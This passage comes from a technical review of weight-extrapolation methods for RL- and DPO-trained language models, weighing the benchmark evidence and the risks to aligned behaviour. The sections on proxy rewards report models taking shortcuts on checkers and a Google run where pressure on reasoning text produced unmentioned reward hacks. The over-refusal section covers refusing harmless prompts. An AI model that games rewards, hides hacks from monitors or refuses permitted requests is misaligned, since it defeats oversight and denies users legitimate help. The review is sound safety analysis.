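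They also showed why the steps between jumps must include real feedback. When they removed reinforcement learning and extrapolated only the changes from training the model on its own extrapolated answers, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 2.4 per cent within 60 steps. The answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to the 8,000-token limit. Each jump had amplified the previous one, and nothing in the loop checked whether the direction was still good.

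### Extrapolating toward a target accuracy

AlphaRL, the method of Cai and colleagues, uses a target accuracy instead of a target step. At each early checkpoint, they calculate the rescaled largest piece of every weight matrix's change, as in the previous section. They then fit a linear relation between the piece's column of numbers and the checkpoint's accuracy on MATH-500, using partial least squares, a form of regression that can handle far more variables than data points. They invert this relation to predict the column at an accuracy of 1, then combine that column with the latest row to get the predicted weight change.

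With only two checkpoints, whose accuracies are y0 and y1, this amounts to choosing

α = (1 − y1) / (y1 − y0)

α is 1 if accuracy has risen from 0.80 to 0.90, and 3 if it has risen only from 0.80 to 0.85. The jump is therefore longer for a run whose progress is slowing, whereas Aitken's method would make it shorter.

It isn't entirely clear what an accuracy of 1 means here. Elsewhere in the paper, Cai and colleagues divide accuracies by that of the fully trained model. If they do so here, the method requires the fully trained model's accuracy, which normally comes from the run the method is supposed to replace. If they don't, the target is a perfect score, which the full run never reaches. Either way, they fit the relation to MATH-500 test scores, so the results on that benchmark are not independent evidence.

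AlphaRL was tested on Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and RLOO. The table gives the average over six benchmarks, five in mathematics and one in graduate-level science. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores because some of the printed averages don't match them.

| Algorithm | 10% of training | With AlphaRL | 40% of training | With AlphaRL | Full training |
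|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.5% | 46.5% | 46.2% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| GRPO | 39.4% | 43.0% | 45.3% | 49.0% | 51.5% |
| RLOO | 39.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% | 48.5% | 51.2% |

AlphaRL's advertised speedup of up to 2.5 times is 1 divided by 0.4, the fraction of training completed, and is based on treating about 96 per cent of the fully trained model's accuracy as a match. After 40 per cent of training, AlphaRL supplied 99 per cent of the remaining improvement with DAPO, but only 59 per cent with GRPO and 44 per cent with RLOO, so only the DAPO result convincingly reaches the same score as full training.

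Cai and colleagues also show three models' answers to a geometry problem. The fully trained model and the model built from the largest pieces begin with the same sentence and reach the correct area of 8, while the base model gets 32/3. Comparisons like this could establish *same behaviour*, but only with many questions, including some outside mathematics.

### A learned predictor between two stretches of training

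NExt, the nonlinear method of Chen and colleagues, is closer to an alternating schedule. They train for 150 steps, make one predicted jump, and then train for another 100 steps. They use LoRA, save a checkpoint every ten steps, and give the predictor only the largest component of each weight change.

The full procedure takes 250 trained steps, 37.5 per cent fewer than the 400 in the ordinary runs used for comparison. The time on four A800 graphics cards fell by about the same proportion, from 18.7 to 11.7 hours for a model with 3 billion weights and from 12 to 7.4 hours for one with 1.5 billion, so fitting the predictor adds very little time.

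The table gives average accuracy on maths tests for four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with two tests for the smaller models and five for the larger ones. RL-Extra extrapolates all the weights linearly. (Chen and colleagues appear to have swapped the citations for AlphaRL and RL-Extra, but their descriptions of the methods make clear which is which.)

| Method | Trained steps | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
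|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all weights | 250 | 18.9% | 29.5% | 23.1% | 26.3% |
| Ordinary training, LoRA | 250 | 20.3% | 27.3% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| AlphaRL | 250 | 19.7% | 28.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% |
| RL-Extra | 250 | 18.7% | 29.6% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| NExt | 250 | 21.6% | 31.0% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary training, all weights | 400 | 21.1% | 30.7% | 24.0% | 27.7% |

NExt beat 400 steps of ordinary training at every size, but by at most 0.6 points. The linear methods did worse than ordinary training of all the weights for the same 250 steps in six of eight comparisons, and in one of the other two they were ahead by only 0.1 points. The speedups in the original papers may therefore not carry over to other models and settings.

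NExt's final scores came partly from the last 100 steps of training, which raised the 1.5B model from 18.8 per cent straight after the jump to 21.6, and the 3B model from 29.1 to 31.0. By the *same score* standard, the result supports replacing 400 steps with the whole schedule, but not with the predicted checkpoint alone. The result also depends on LoRA. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the 3B model finished at 28.7 per cent, below ordinary training for the same number of steps.

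The NExt evaluation went further beyond mathematics than those of the other groups. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to biology, the NExt models' averages were within 0.7 points of those from 400 steps of ordinary training. This is useful evidence that the method works beyond maths problems, but answering a law question is still very different from declining a harmful request.

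### One direction for each tensor

RELEX, the method of Wei and colleagues, uses no learned predictor and no training after the jump. It needs the starting model and a checkpoint from every step of an observation window, such as the first 75 steps. For each tensor, it then works in three steps:

1. **Find one direction.** Subtract the starting weights W_0 from each checkpoint to get a displacement d_t for each step t. Singular value decomposition of all the displacements together gives the direction v, a list of numbers with length 1, that accounts for as much of their squared length as possible.
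2. **Fit a line to the movement along it.** The position at step t is the dot product c_t = d_t · v. Least squares gives the line c(t) = at + b that best fits these positions.
3. **Read off a later step.** The predicted weights at step T are W_0 + (aT + b)v.

For example, suppose a tensor has two weights, which have moved by (3, 1), (6, −1) and (9, 1) thousandths after 25, 50 and 75 steps. Nearly all the movement is in the first weight, so v is about (0.999, 0.049). The positions along v are 3.05, 5.94 and 9.04, and a line fitted to them reaches 59.9 at step 500. RELEX therefore predicts changes of 59.9 and 2.9 thousandths. A line from the starting model through step 75 would give 60 and 6.7, because it extends the second weight's latest fluctuation as if it were a trend.

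The calculation takes little compute, but storing the checkpoints may take a lot of disk space. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so storing a checkpoint for every step in a 100-step window takes about 1.6 TB.

Wei and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on the MATH dataset for 500 steps, until they stopped improving. Every extrapolation method in the table had access to the same early part of the run, 15 per cent of the steps for the two smaller models and 20 per cent for the largest. The averages cover MATH and five competition-style tests not used in training.

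| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | Average | Qwen3-4B, MATH | Average | Qwen3-8B, MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.2% | 19.1% | 64.0% | 26.2% | 73.9% | 30.8% |
| ExPO | 67.7% | 27.2% | 82.7% | 39.8% | 85.5% | 41.7% |
| AlphaRL | 67.3% | 26.3% | 80.7% | 36.6% | 85.0% | 41.5% |
| Logit extrapolation | 64.9% | 25.0% | 79.2% | 36.7% | 81.8% | 40.7% |
| Raw weight extrapolation | 70.4% | 28.3% | 82.8% | 40.3% | 87.2% | 43.7% |
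| RELEX | 71.6% | 30.0% | 85.6% | 43.0% | 87.4% | 46.2% |
| Full training | 71.5% | 28.4% | 85.5% | 42.3% | 88.5% | 47.1% |

RELEX beat the other extrapolation methods in every column and came close to full training. ExPO and raw weight extrapolation use the same formula, so the gap between them must come from a different α or a different earlier checkpoint. ExPO used a fixed α here, although Zheng and colleagues consider searching for α part of the method. Logit extrapolation did worst on MATH for all three models, even though it beat the trained model in Wang and colleagues' tests. Extrapolating this far may be the reason, because weight and logit extrapolation diverge quickly as α grows.

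The table has no row for the trained model at the end of the observation window, so it doesn't show how much improvement had happened by then. The RELEX models for step 100, only 25 steps beyond a 75-step window, give some idea. They scored 67.8, 79.6 and 83.7 per cent on MATH, which represents between two thirds and five sixths of the improvement from full training. Extrapolating to step 500 added another 3 to 6 points. In these runs, 15 per cent of the training does recover nearly all of the benefit, but largely because the first 15 or 20 per cent of the steps bring most of it anyway.

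The averages are nearly tied, but scores on single tests differ more. The RELEX version of Qwen3-4B scored 4.6 points lower than the trained one on AIME 2026 and 4.6 points higher on HMMT 2025, another competition. These tests have so few problems that the gaps may be partly luck.

For a typical tensor of the 1.5B model, the angle and length measured at step 500, discussed in the previous section, put the predicted weights about 2.5 times as far from the trained weights as the starting weights are. Assuming that training changes nothing would therefore predict the weights better. RELEX is good evidence that a predicted checkpoint can get the same score as a trained one, but it is also direct evidence that the two don't have the same weights.

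### How far ahead RELEX works

The RELEX abstract reports "continued improvement" when extrapolating to 10 to 20 times the observation window, such as from 50 observed steps to step 1,000. Wei and colleagues tested this with four windows. The table shows accuracy on MATH, with each model's score after 500 steps of full training in brackets.

| Model | Steps observed | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
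|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (71.5%) | 50 | 68.5% | 70.2% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| | 75 | 70.0% | 70.9% | 71.6% | 65.7% | 68.4% |
| | 100 | 68.6% | 70.2% | 70.4% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| | 125 | 69.1% | 70.5% | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (85.5%) | 50 | 81.7% | 83.8% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| | 75 | 81.7% | 84.2% | 85.6% | 82.7% | 73.6% |
| | 100 | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 79.0% | 61.3% |
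| | 125 | 83.7% | 84.9% | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (88.5%) | 50 | 84.9% | 86.2% | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| | 75 | 85.9% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 78.3% | 50.4% |
| | 100 | 85.6% | 86.4% | 87.7% | 87.4% | 82.4% |
| | 125 | 86.0% | 86.6% | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

The example in the abstract fails for all three models. With 50 observed steps, every model scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500, and Qwen3-8B fell to 22.7 per cent, far below its 73.9 per cent before training. Among the table's nine forecasts at exactly ten times the observed window, accuracy was still rising in two, steady in one, and had dropped in six, sometimes drastically. The models that kept improving past step 500 had windows of 100 or 125 steps and peaked at 6 to 7.5 times the window.

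Training stopped at step 500, so there are no trained models to compare with the forecasts for steps 750 and 1,000. With the longest window, Qwen3-8B kept 85.6 per cent at step 1,000, which shows that the prediction was still usable but doesn't show that it matched what further training would have produced.

For Qwen3-8B, most of the difference between the windows disappears when α is the same. The forecasts from 50 steps to 400 and from 125 steps to 1,000 both have an α of 7, and they scored 86.2 and 85.6 per cent. At an α of 9, the three available forecasts scored between 78 and 85 per cent, and all forecasts with an α above 12 did worse than the starting model. A longer window seems to help this model mainly because it shortens the extrapolation.

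Qwen3-4B does the opposite. At step 1,000 its score falls steadily as the window gets longer, from 78.3 to 50.9 per cent, even though α falls from 19 to 7. But the longer windows also gave higher scores early on, with 83.7 per cent at step 200 against 81.7. They may have produced a line that moves faster in the useful direction, so the model both improved and overshot sooner. Wei and colleagues suggest instead that the leading direction found early in a run is more stable in some models than in others.

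The RELEX paper gives no rule for choosing the window. Its main results use 75, 75 and 100 steps for the three models, the same windows that scored best on MATH at step 500 in the sweep. (For Qwen3-8B, the sweep gives 87.7 per cent and the main table 87.4.) If the windows were chosen by those scores, some of RELEX's success on MATH comes from picking the best of four. The worst windows scored 70.4, 83.7 and 84.7 per cent, which is 1 to 4 points below full training.

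Choosing among windows of up to 125 steps requires training for all 125, a quarter of the full run instead of 15 or 20 per cent. It also requires a set of problems for scoring the candidates. Wei and colleagues propose tracking how much the leading direction turns during training and stopping once it settles, but they leave that for later work.

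## When the training signal is an imperfect proxy

An extrapolated model can exactly match the result of longer training and still be worse than the checkpoint it came from, because longer training sometimes makes a model worse. Training raises a proxy reward, a measurable score that developers use in place of what people want. At first, a higher proxy reward usually goes with a better model, but later the model may raise its score mostly by exploiting the score's flaws. Comparing extrapolated weights with trained ones can't reveal this problem, because extrapolated weights that matched perfectly would have the same problem.

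### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising against an imperfect proxy in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgements throughout would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings to serve as proxies, then optimised language models against the proxies, either with reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Under heavy optimisation, the proxy score kept rising while the large reward model's score peaked and then fell.

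Simple formulas fitted the large model's scores. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are

d(a − bd) for keeping the best of n answers

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy. Both curves bend downward everywhere, so a straight line through two points on either curve always predicts too high a score further on.

For example, let true quality be d(1 − 0.1d) and the proxy score be d. The last column linearly extrapolates from the first two values of true quality.

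| d | Proxy score | True quality | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.2 |

Quality peaks at d = 5 and falls back to 1.6 by d = 8, where the line predicts 5.8. A line through the first two proxy scores predicts all the later proxy scores exactly, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not notice that the model gets worse after d = 5.

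For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved, so d is roughly proportional to that distance. If the checkpoints lie at d = 1 and d = 2 on a straight path, the best α is therefore 3, and an α of 6 gives no improvement over the later checkpoint. If they lie at d = 3 and d = 4, the best α is 1, which raises quality by only 0.1.

The KL penalty normally limits how far a model goes along such a curve. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reinforcement-learning runs, a stronger penalty gave a higher proxy score at the same d but no measurable gain in true quality, so it worked much like stopping early. Extrapolating log-probabilities weakens the penalty, so if a developer has chosen β to end training near the peak, extrapolation undoes that choice.

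DPO has no separate reward model, but its preference pairs are a proxy too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality with DPO and two related methods. Quality often started to fall before the first pass through the data ended, so a short DPO run isn't necessarily safe.

The checking program in RLVR is also a proxy, because a model can exploit anything the program fails to check. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, ran leading models through 25 scenarios designed to detect such shortcuts. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took shortcuts in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Because the rates vary so much, a developer can't tell from the training method alone whether a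 displacement contains a habit of cheating.

### Answer length in the ExPO experiments

The preferred answers in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the shortened DPO runs, average 319 tokens, and the rejected ones average 277. A model can therefore fit the preferences partly by writing longer answers. Zheng and colleagues plotted the extrapolated models' answer lengths at each α. For the model trained on 40 per cent of the data, a very small α made the answers much longer, but the reward did not keep rising with length. Models trained with higher learning rates or for more passes over the data also wrote longer answers at small α, with little gain in reward.

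The highest rewards usually came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens, about 60 to 90 per cent longer than the preferred answers in the training data. Some of the extra length may have been useful detail, but the AlpacaEval results suggest that much of it wasn't. Correcting the win rates for length shrank the 40 per cent run's gain from 5.6 points to 2.0, and the 20 per cent run's from 14.2 to 8.4.

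Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model from the 40 per cent run also learned length as a shortcut. The fully trained model doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Its gain shrank only from 3.3 points to 2.8, although it had trained on the most data. It also had the smallest α, 0.3, which limited how much extrapolation could lengthen its answers.

Zheng and colleagues chose α with a reward model that had not been used to label the data or train the models. This reduces the risk of reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers intended) but gives little protection against flaws that many scorers share, such as a bias toward long answers.

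### Stopping before the model learns the flaw

Extrapolation multiplies the entire weight change from the starting model to the checkpoint by 1 + α, including both useful learning and flaws. Changing α therefore doesn't alter the ratio between them, though choosing a different checkpoint can.

Suppose that after 100 steps a run has gained 4 units of quality and 0.4 units of unwanted length, and after 200 steps it has gained 6 units of quality and 1.8 of unwanted length. To reach 8 units of quality, a developer could extrapolate from step 100 with α = 1, which brings the unwanted length to 0.8. Extrapolating from step 200 needs an α of only 1/3, but it brings the unwanted length to 2.4, three times as much. The earlier checkpoint is the better choice, even though it is weaker and needs a larger α.

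This could explain why the 20 per cent run gave the best extrapolated model. The 5 and 10 per cent runs should have learned even less about length, but their best rewards were lower. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to having too little data to give an accurate direction. A developer would then want a checkpoint late enough to have a reliable direction but early enough to have avoided the flaw.

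Such a checkpoint exists only if the model learns the useful behaviour first. It may instead pick up easy-to-learn flaws first, as probably happened when Zheng and colleagues put the pairs with the largest length differences at the start of training. In that case, it may be better to use a checkpoint from after the flaw appeared as θ0. Both checkpoints then contain the flaw, so subtracting one from the other removes it from the displacement. Extrapolation would leave the flaw in the model but not amplify it.

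### Training under loose and strict tests

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, ran the most direct experiment on extrapolation with a flawed reward. (This is not the Zheng who led the ExPO work.) The team trained models on competitive programming, where a program must give the right output within time and memory limits. A brute-force program that tries every possibility often works on small inputs but takes far too long on large ones. If the tests contain only small inputs, training still rewards it.

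The team varied the severity of this flaw. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test with an input shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise. They trained a separate model for each k from 2 to 6 and one more on all the tests. With k = 2, the reward excluded every test with an input of 100 characters or more. Within each setting, all the runs began from the same SFT model and used the same problems. None had a KL penalty.

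They did this with a 32-billion-weight model in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and working in a computer terminal. They also trained a 7-billion-weight model in the first setting. To compare the models, they used the full tests of LiveCodeBench and sorted the results into four groups:

- **Correct:** the program passed every test.
- **Resource-limit failure:** it ran out of time or memory.
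- **Correctness failure:** it gave a wrong answer or crashed.
- **Format error:** the output contained no readable program.

On the hard problems, stricter rewards produced fewer programs that ran out of time or memory, but more that were wrong. The share of problems solved hardly changed. The smaller model showed the same trade-off on medium problems, so the trade-off seems to arise wherever problems are near the limit of a model's ability.

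These labels are imperfect, because a slow program may also contain a bug but run out of time before the bug shows. When Zheng, Chambon and colleagues gave the slow programs 100 times as long, 16 to 40 per cent passed all the tests. An automatic judge assessed the programs that still ran out of time, and people reviewed the disagreements. In all, 5 to 32 per cent of the original resource-limit failures turned out to be incorrect programs. The trade-off remained after the labels were corrected.

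Adding more tests does not necessarily make a reward stricter. The team also trained a model on an older dataset that had more tests but fewer large inputs. That model hit resource limits on 28.9 per cent of its attempts at hard problems, compared with 15.8 per cent for a model trained on the newer dataset.

### Beyond both models

If θ0 is the model trained under the loose reward and θ1 the one trained under the strict reward, then α = −1 gives the loose model and α = 0 gives the strict one. Values in between reproduced the trade-off seen in the separately trained models. When α was above 0, programs ran out of time or memory less often than those of any trained model, but they were wrong more often. When α was below −1, the reverse happened.

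With the Python tool, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly level from α = −1.5 to 0.5, which is half a displacement past each model. Further out, the trade-off continued, but the share solved dropped because format errors rose sharply, mostly from the model reaching its token limit. The pattern was clearest in the terminal setting. With reasoning alone, the results were more scattered and got worse sooner. The smaller model had a narrower stable range, and format errors dominated once extrapolation went more than one displacement past the loose model.

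The team also tested whether correct programs became faster. They compared the strict model with the extrapolated model at α = 1 on 141 medium and hard problems that both had solved, timing each program on its five largest inputs. The extrapolated model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.27. Where the strict model's program took more than a second, the extrapolated model's programs were 1.30 times as fast on average, but they were as slow or slower on 29 per cent of these problems.

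An automatic judge attributed 47.9 per cent of the clear improvements to better algorithms or data structures, and 32.7 per cent to smaller savings such as faster input reading. But the comparison leaves out any problems that extrapolation caused the model to fail, and α = 1 is outside the range where the share of problems solved stayed level.

Although the share of hard problems solved stayed level, which problems the models solved changed considerably across the range of α. They solved 24.4 per cent of the hard problems at every value of α, 28.5 per cent at none, and the other 47.2 per cent at only some. Neighbouring values of α shared more than 80 per cent of their solved problems, but the most distant ones shared only about 55 per cent.

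### Suppressing a known exploit

The experiment also suggests a way to remove a known exploit. Developers can train one model under a reward that encourages the exploit and another under the strictest reward they have, then extrapolate from the first through the second. This can suppress the exploit further than the strict reward did, without any new tests.

Neither model descends from the other, and ExPO failed on pairs like that. The difference is in what the two runs share. Let b be the weights of their common starting model and c the part of the learning that is the same in both. Let l be what the loose run added to this and s what the strict run added. The extrapolated weights are

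b + c + (1 + α)s − αl

The shared learning c appears exactly once, however large α is. Only the difference between the runs grows.

For example, suppose both runs add 10 units of programming skill, while the loose run adds 4 units of a habit of writing slow programs and the strict run adds 1. If these effects simply add up, extrapolating from the loose model through the strict one with α = 1/3 removes the habit and leaves the skill at 10. Extrapolating from the SFT model through the strict one with the same α raises the skill to 13.3 but also the habit to 1.33, because it amplifies everything the strict run learned.

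The formula also shows why the runs should differ in only one respect. If the strict run also used different problems or a higher learning rate, l and s would include the effects of those changes, and extrapolation would amplify them. Even well-matched runs differ by chance. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues found that the weight difference between their models was spread almost evenly across most layers, yet swapping only the middle half of the layers reproduced the whole change in behaviour. Much of the difference may therefore be unrelated to slow programs, and extrapolation also multiplies that part.

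Even when the runs are matched, the direction can affect more than one behaviour, and here it also made more programs wrong. In the example above, an α of 1 would take the slow-program habit to −2, and the model might then avoid a simple method even when it was the only correct one it could find. A smooth trade-off between two models doesn't guarantee useful extrapolation either. When the team interpolated between a model that did better on a single attempt and one that did better over many attempts, the trade-off was smooth, but extrapolating added only modest gains.

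This method doesn't save training, because it requires an extra run. For the 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning alone, each run used 256 H100 GPUs for about 44 hours, or about 11,000 GPU-hours. The method also works only for exploits that developers can deliberately encourage. An exploit that both rewards miss would be part of c, so extrapolation would neither amplify nor remove it.

### Hidden shortcuts in a Google training run

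A model can also appear to behave better because it has become better at hiding bad behaviour. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and developers can search those thoughts for plans to cheat. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for a Google training run that put direct pressure on the content of those thoughts. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

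The run was small and did not produce a production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

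In a comparable run without this direct pressure on the thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the silence. Concealment can also arise in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments that added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning on open models. The models still learned to hack, but their written thoughts misleadingly described genuine attempts to solve the problem.

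Google's figures come from ordinary training, not extrapolation. But the displacement from such a run would contain both the drop in talk of hacking and the rise in silent hacking, and a positive α could extend both. A developer who chose α by counting suspicious words in the model's thoughts would then favour models that hacked without mentioning it.

The comparison run could in principle serve as the strict model, and the run that put pressure on the thoughts as the loose one. If the two differed only in that pressure, extrapolating from the loose model through the strict one might make the model more open about its shortcuts, though it wouldn't necessarily take fewer. The developer would have to examine the solutions themselves to find out whether it did.

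## Which aligned behaviours could regress, and how

Alignment training teaches a model many behaviours, and an extrapolated model can score better overall while losing some of them. It might become less honest, for example, or start refusing harmless requests. Few researchers have looked for such losses. The direct evidence consists of a few sample answers, benchmark scores for truthfulness, and one set of experiments on whether refusals survive later fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have published how often extrapolated models refuse harmless requests or flatter their users, so for those behaviours the evidence comes from ordinary training.

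### Refusals that get firmer, then fall apart

Liu and colleagues asked the Zephyr chat model how to make a fake credit card, using DeRa to vary α. The SFT model alone (α = −1) gave instructions. At α = −0.83, the answer condemned crime but then gave a general overview. The ordinary DPO model (α = 0) strongly advised against it. At α = 9, the warning was firmer, but some of its words ran together. With only one answer per setting and none between 0 and 9, we can't estimate a refusal rate or tell where the text starts to break down.

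Their second example concerns honesty. They trained PaLM 2 to rewrite a list of arguments for and against a policy as natural prose, with a reward for not inventing new ones. With almost no alignment, the model added arguments. At α = 1, it rewrote the list faithfully. At α = 4, it inserted stray characters and copied the arguments word for word, which avoids inventing new ones but doesn't turn the list into natural prose.

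*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough safety tests. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, then split the change in each weight matrix into pieces by singular value decomposition. LoX extrapolates only the largest pieces. For their main model, the six largest were enough to preserve its refusals, and the researchers extrapolated these six with α = 1.25.

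LoX was meant to keep the attack success rate low when someone fine-tuned the model again, and it often did. This rate is the share of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o mini gave the model's answer the worst safety rating. It was already zero after DPO. After further training on 100 harmful examples, the rate was 63 per cent without LoX and 9 per cent with it. After training on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, it was 52 per cent without LoX and 7 per cent with it.

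Extrapolation sometimes made the model more vulnerable to attack, however. An attack that trains the model on ten examples of absolute obedience succeeded 84 per cent of the time without LoX. With LoX, the success rate averaged 42 per cent over three runs, which gave 12, 38 and 77 per cent. With a smaller extrapolation factor (α = 0.5), it was 98 per cent. For a model trained on about a third as much preference data, LoX raised the rate from 69 to 81 per cent.

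The extrapolated models also wrote worse answers before any further fine-tuning. At α = 1.25, LoX answered a request for lessons in identity theft with "No such thing" and some other harmful requests with a single word. At α = 1.5 it produced nonsense. When Perin and colleagues extrapolated the whole displacement, as ExPO does, the nonsense began at 1.25. An attack success rate can't detect this problem, because nonsense doesn't help anyone commit a crime. Ratings of answer quality, from 1 to 5, do show it:

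| Model | Helpfulness | Factuality | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 2.08 | 2.50 | 2.16 |
| Six largest pieces, α = 1.25 | 1.79 | 2.33 | 2.09 |
| Whole displacement, α = 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.93 | 1.80 |

Factuality measurably declined, though part of the decline may come from incoherent answers rather than false ones. The experiments didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't show whether the curt refusals spread to those.

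### Truthfulness in the ExPO models

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolation raised the scores of all twelve finished models by 0.1 to 4.7 points, with an average gain of 2.0. The three Tülu 2 models gained the most. There is therefore no sign that extrapolation at these small coefficients makes models repeat more falsehoods. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.8 points, while GSM8K arithmetic improved for six models and got worse for the other six.

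However, a higher TruthfulQA score may partly reflect caution. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) strengthened refusals in Llama 2 7B Chat by adding a vector to its internal activations. The model became more conservative, which helps on TruthfulQA, but its general knowledge scores fell. The ExPO models' knowledge scores hardly changed, so they don't closely fit this pattern. But Zheng and colleagues didn't report refusal rates, which would have shown whether caution contributed to the higher scores.

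The Zephyr model also gives a rough test of whether extrapolation continues the changes made by training. Liu and colleagues report that its TruthfulQA score was 43.6 before DPO, and it was about 57.4 afterwards. Continuing this trend with an α of 0.1 would add 1.4 points, and ExPO added 0.9. On GSM8K, DPO had lowered the score from 36.5 to about 12 per cent, so the same reasoning predicts a further loss of 2 or 3 points, but ExPO more than doubled the score, as described earlier. A regression during training is a reason to test the extrapolated model for the same problem, but it doesn't prove that the problem will get worse.

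### From numerical failures to behaviours

The table lists the ways extrapolation can fail and the behaviour each might produce. Where the evidence comes only from ordinary training, the effect of extrapolation is an inference.

| Failure | Possible behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot in a finished trait | Refusals shrink to a word or two | Measured on extrapolated models; overshoot as the cause is inferred |
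| Overshoot in a finished trait | Refusal of harmless requests, excess caution | Measured only in ordinary training |
| Overshoot in a finished trait | Flattery | Measured only in ordinary training |
| Amplified noise, or weights outside the region where the model works | Incoherent text, broken formats | Measured on extrapolated models; the cause is inferred |
| Accurate continuation of an unwanted change | Weaker refusals | Measured only in ordinary training |
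| Change of direction or sudden transition | Broad misalignment that early checkpoints don't reveal | Measured only in ordinary training |
| Curvature, a wrong exponent or a falling learning rate | Too much of a trait the model is still learning | Inferred |
| Oscillation | Return of a behaviour that training was correcting | Inferred |

Incoherence is the best-documented failure, but noise may not be its main cause. *LARA* (2026) trains small add-on modules that correct a model's internal signals, then multiplies those corrections by up to three, which is comparable to an α of 2. Once the corrections exceeded their trained strength, the model's ability to predict text from its training distribution collapsed abruptly with modules at six layers but declined gently with a module at only one. This suggests that overshoot compounds from layer to layer, which could happen even if the weights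 contained no noise.

### How a rising average can hide a regression

Suppose that helpfulness and caution both start at level 0 and are ideal at level 1, and that each trait's score is 100 × [1 − (level − 1)²]. Too much caution lowers the score, just as too little does. Training has raised caution to 1 but helpfulness only to 0.5. Extrapolating both with the same α multiplies both levels by 1 + α.

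| α | Helpfulness score | Caution score | Average, equal weights | Average, 90% helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 100 | 87.5 | 77.5 |
| 0.2 | 84 | 96 | 90 | 85.2 |
| 0.7 | 97.8 | 51 | 74.4 | 93.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

With equal weights, the best α is 0.2, which raises the average by 2.5 points although caution falls by 4. If nine tenths of the test measures helpfulness, the best α is about 0.7, and caution loses nearly half its score. Even at α = 1, where caution scores zero, this weighted average is 12.5 points higher than without extrapolation. A search that scores answers to ordinary chat prompts, as ExPO's does, could choose an α that reduces caution without the loss showing in its scores.

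The first-order argument for ExPO doesn't rule out regressions in individual behaviours. *NLSR* (2024), a method for restoring safety after harmful fine-tuning, uses the same argument and states that the later checkpoint must not already be at a local maximum. That condition may hold for alignment as a whole, but it fails for any single trait that has already reached its best level.

### Over-refusal

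Refusal is a likely candidate for overshoot because models can learn it quickly and apply it too widely. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes exaggerated refusal of harmless prompts as a known side effect of stronger safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, after fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, resisted over 90 per cent of attacks but also rejected more than 20 per cent of prompts that only seemed harmful. In a smaller Qwen model, over-refusal appeared early in fine-tuning.

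The paper's explanation is that an update that makes refusal more likely for one prompt also makes it more likely for prompts the model treats as similar. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes that similarity, so the model doesn't learn to tell real threats from apparent ones.

Extrapolation could make a model refuse many more harmless requests while barely changing how often it refuses harmful ones. Suppose training raises the log-odds of refusal, the natural log of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of answering, from −2 to 4 for a harmful request and from −4 to −1 for a harmless one that sounds similar. The model then refuses the harmful request 98 per cent of the time and the harmless one 27 per cent of the time. Extrapolating with α = 0.5 adds half of each change again, which takes the log-odds to 7 and 0.5. Refusal rises to 99.9 per cent for the harmful request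 and 62 per cent for the harmless one. A test that contains only harmful requests would show a small improvement and miss the increase in refusals of harmless ones.

### Flattery

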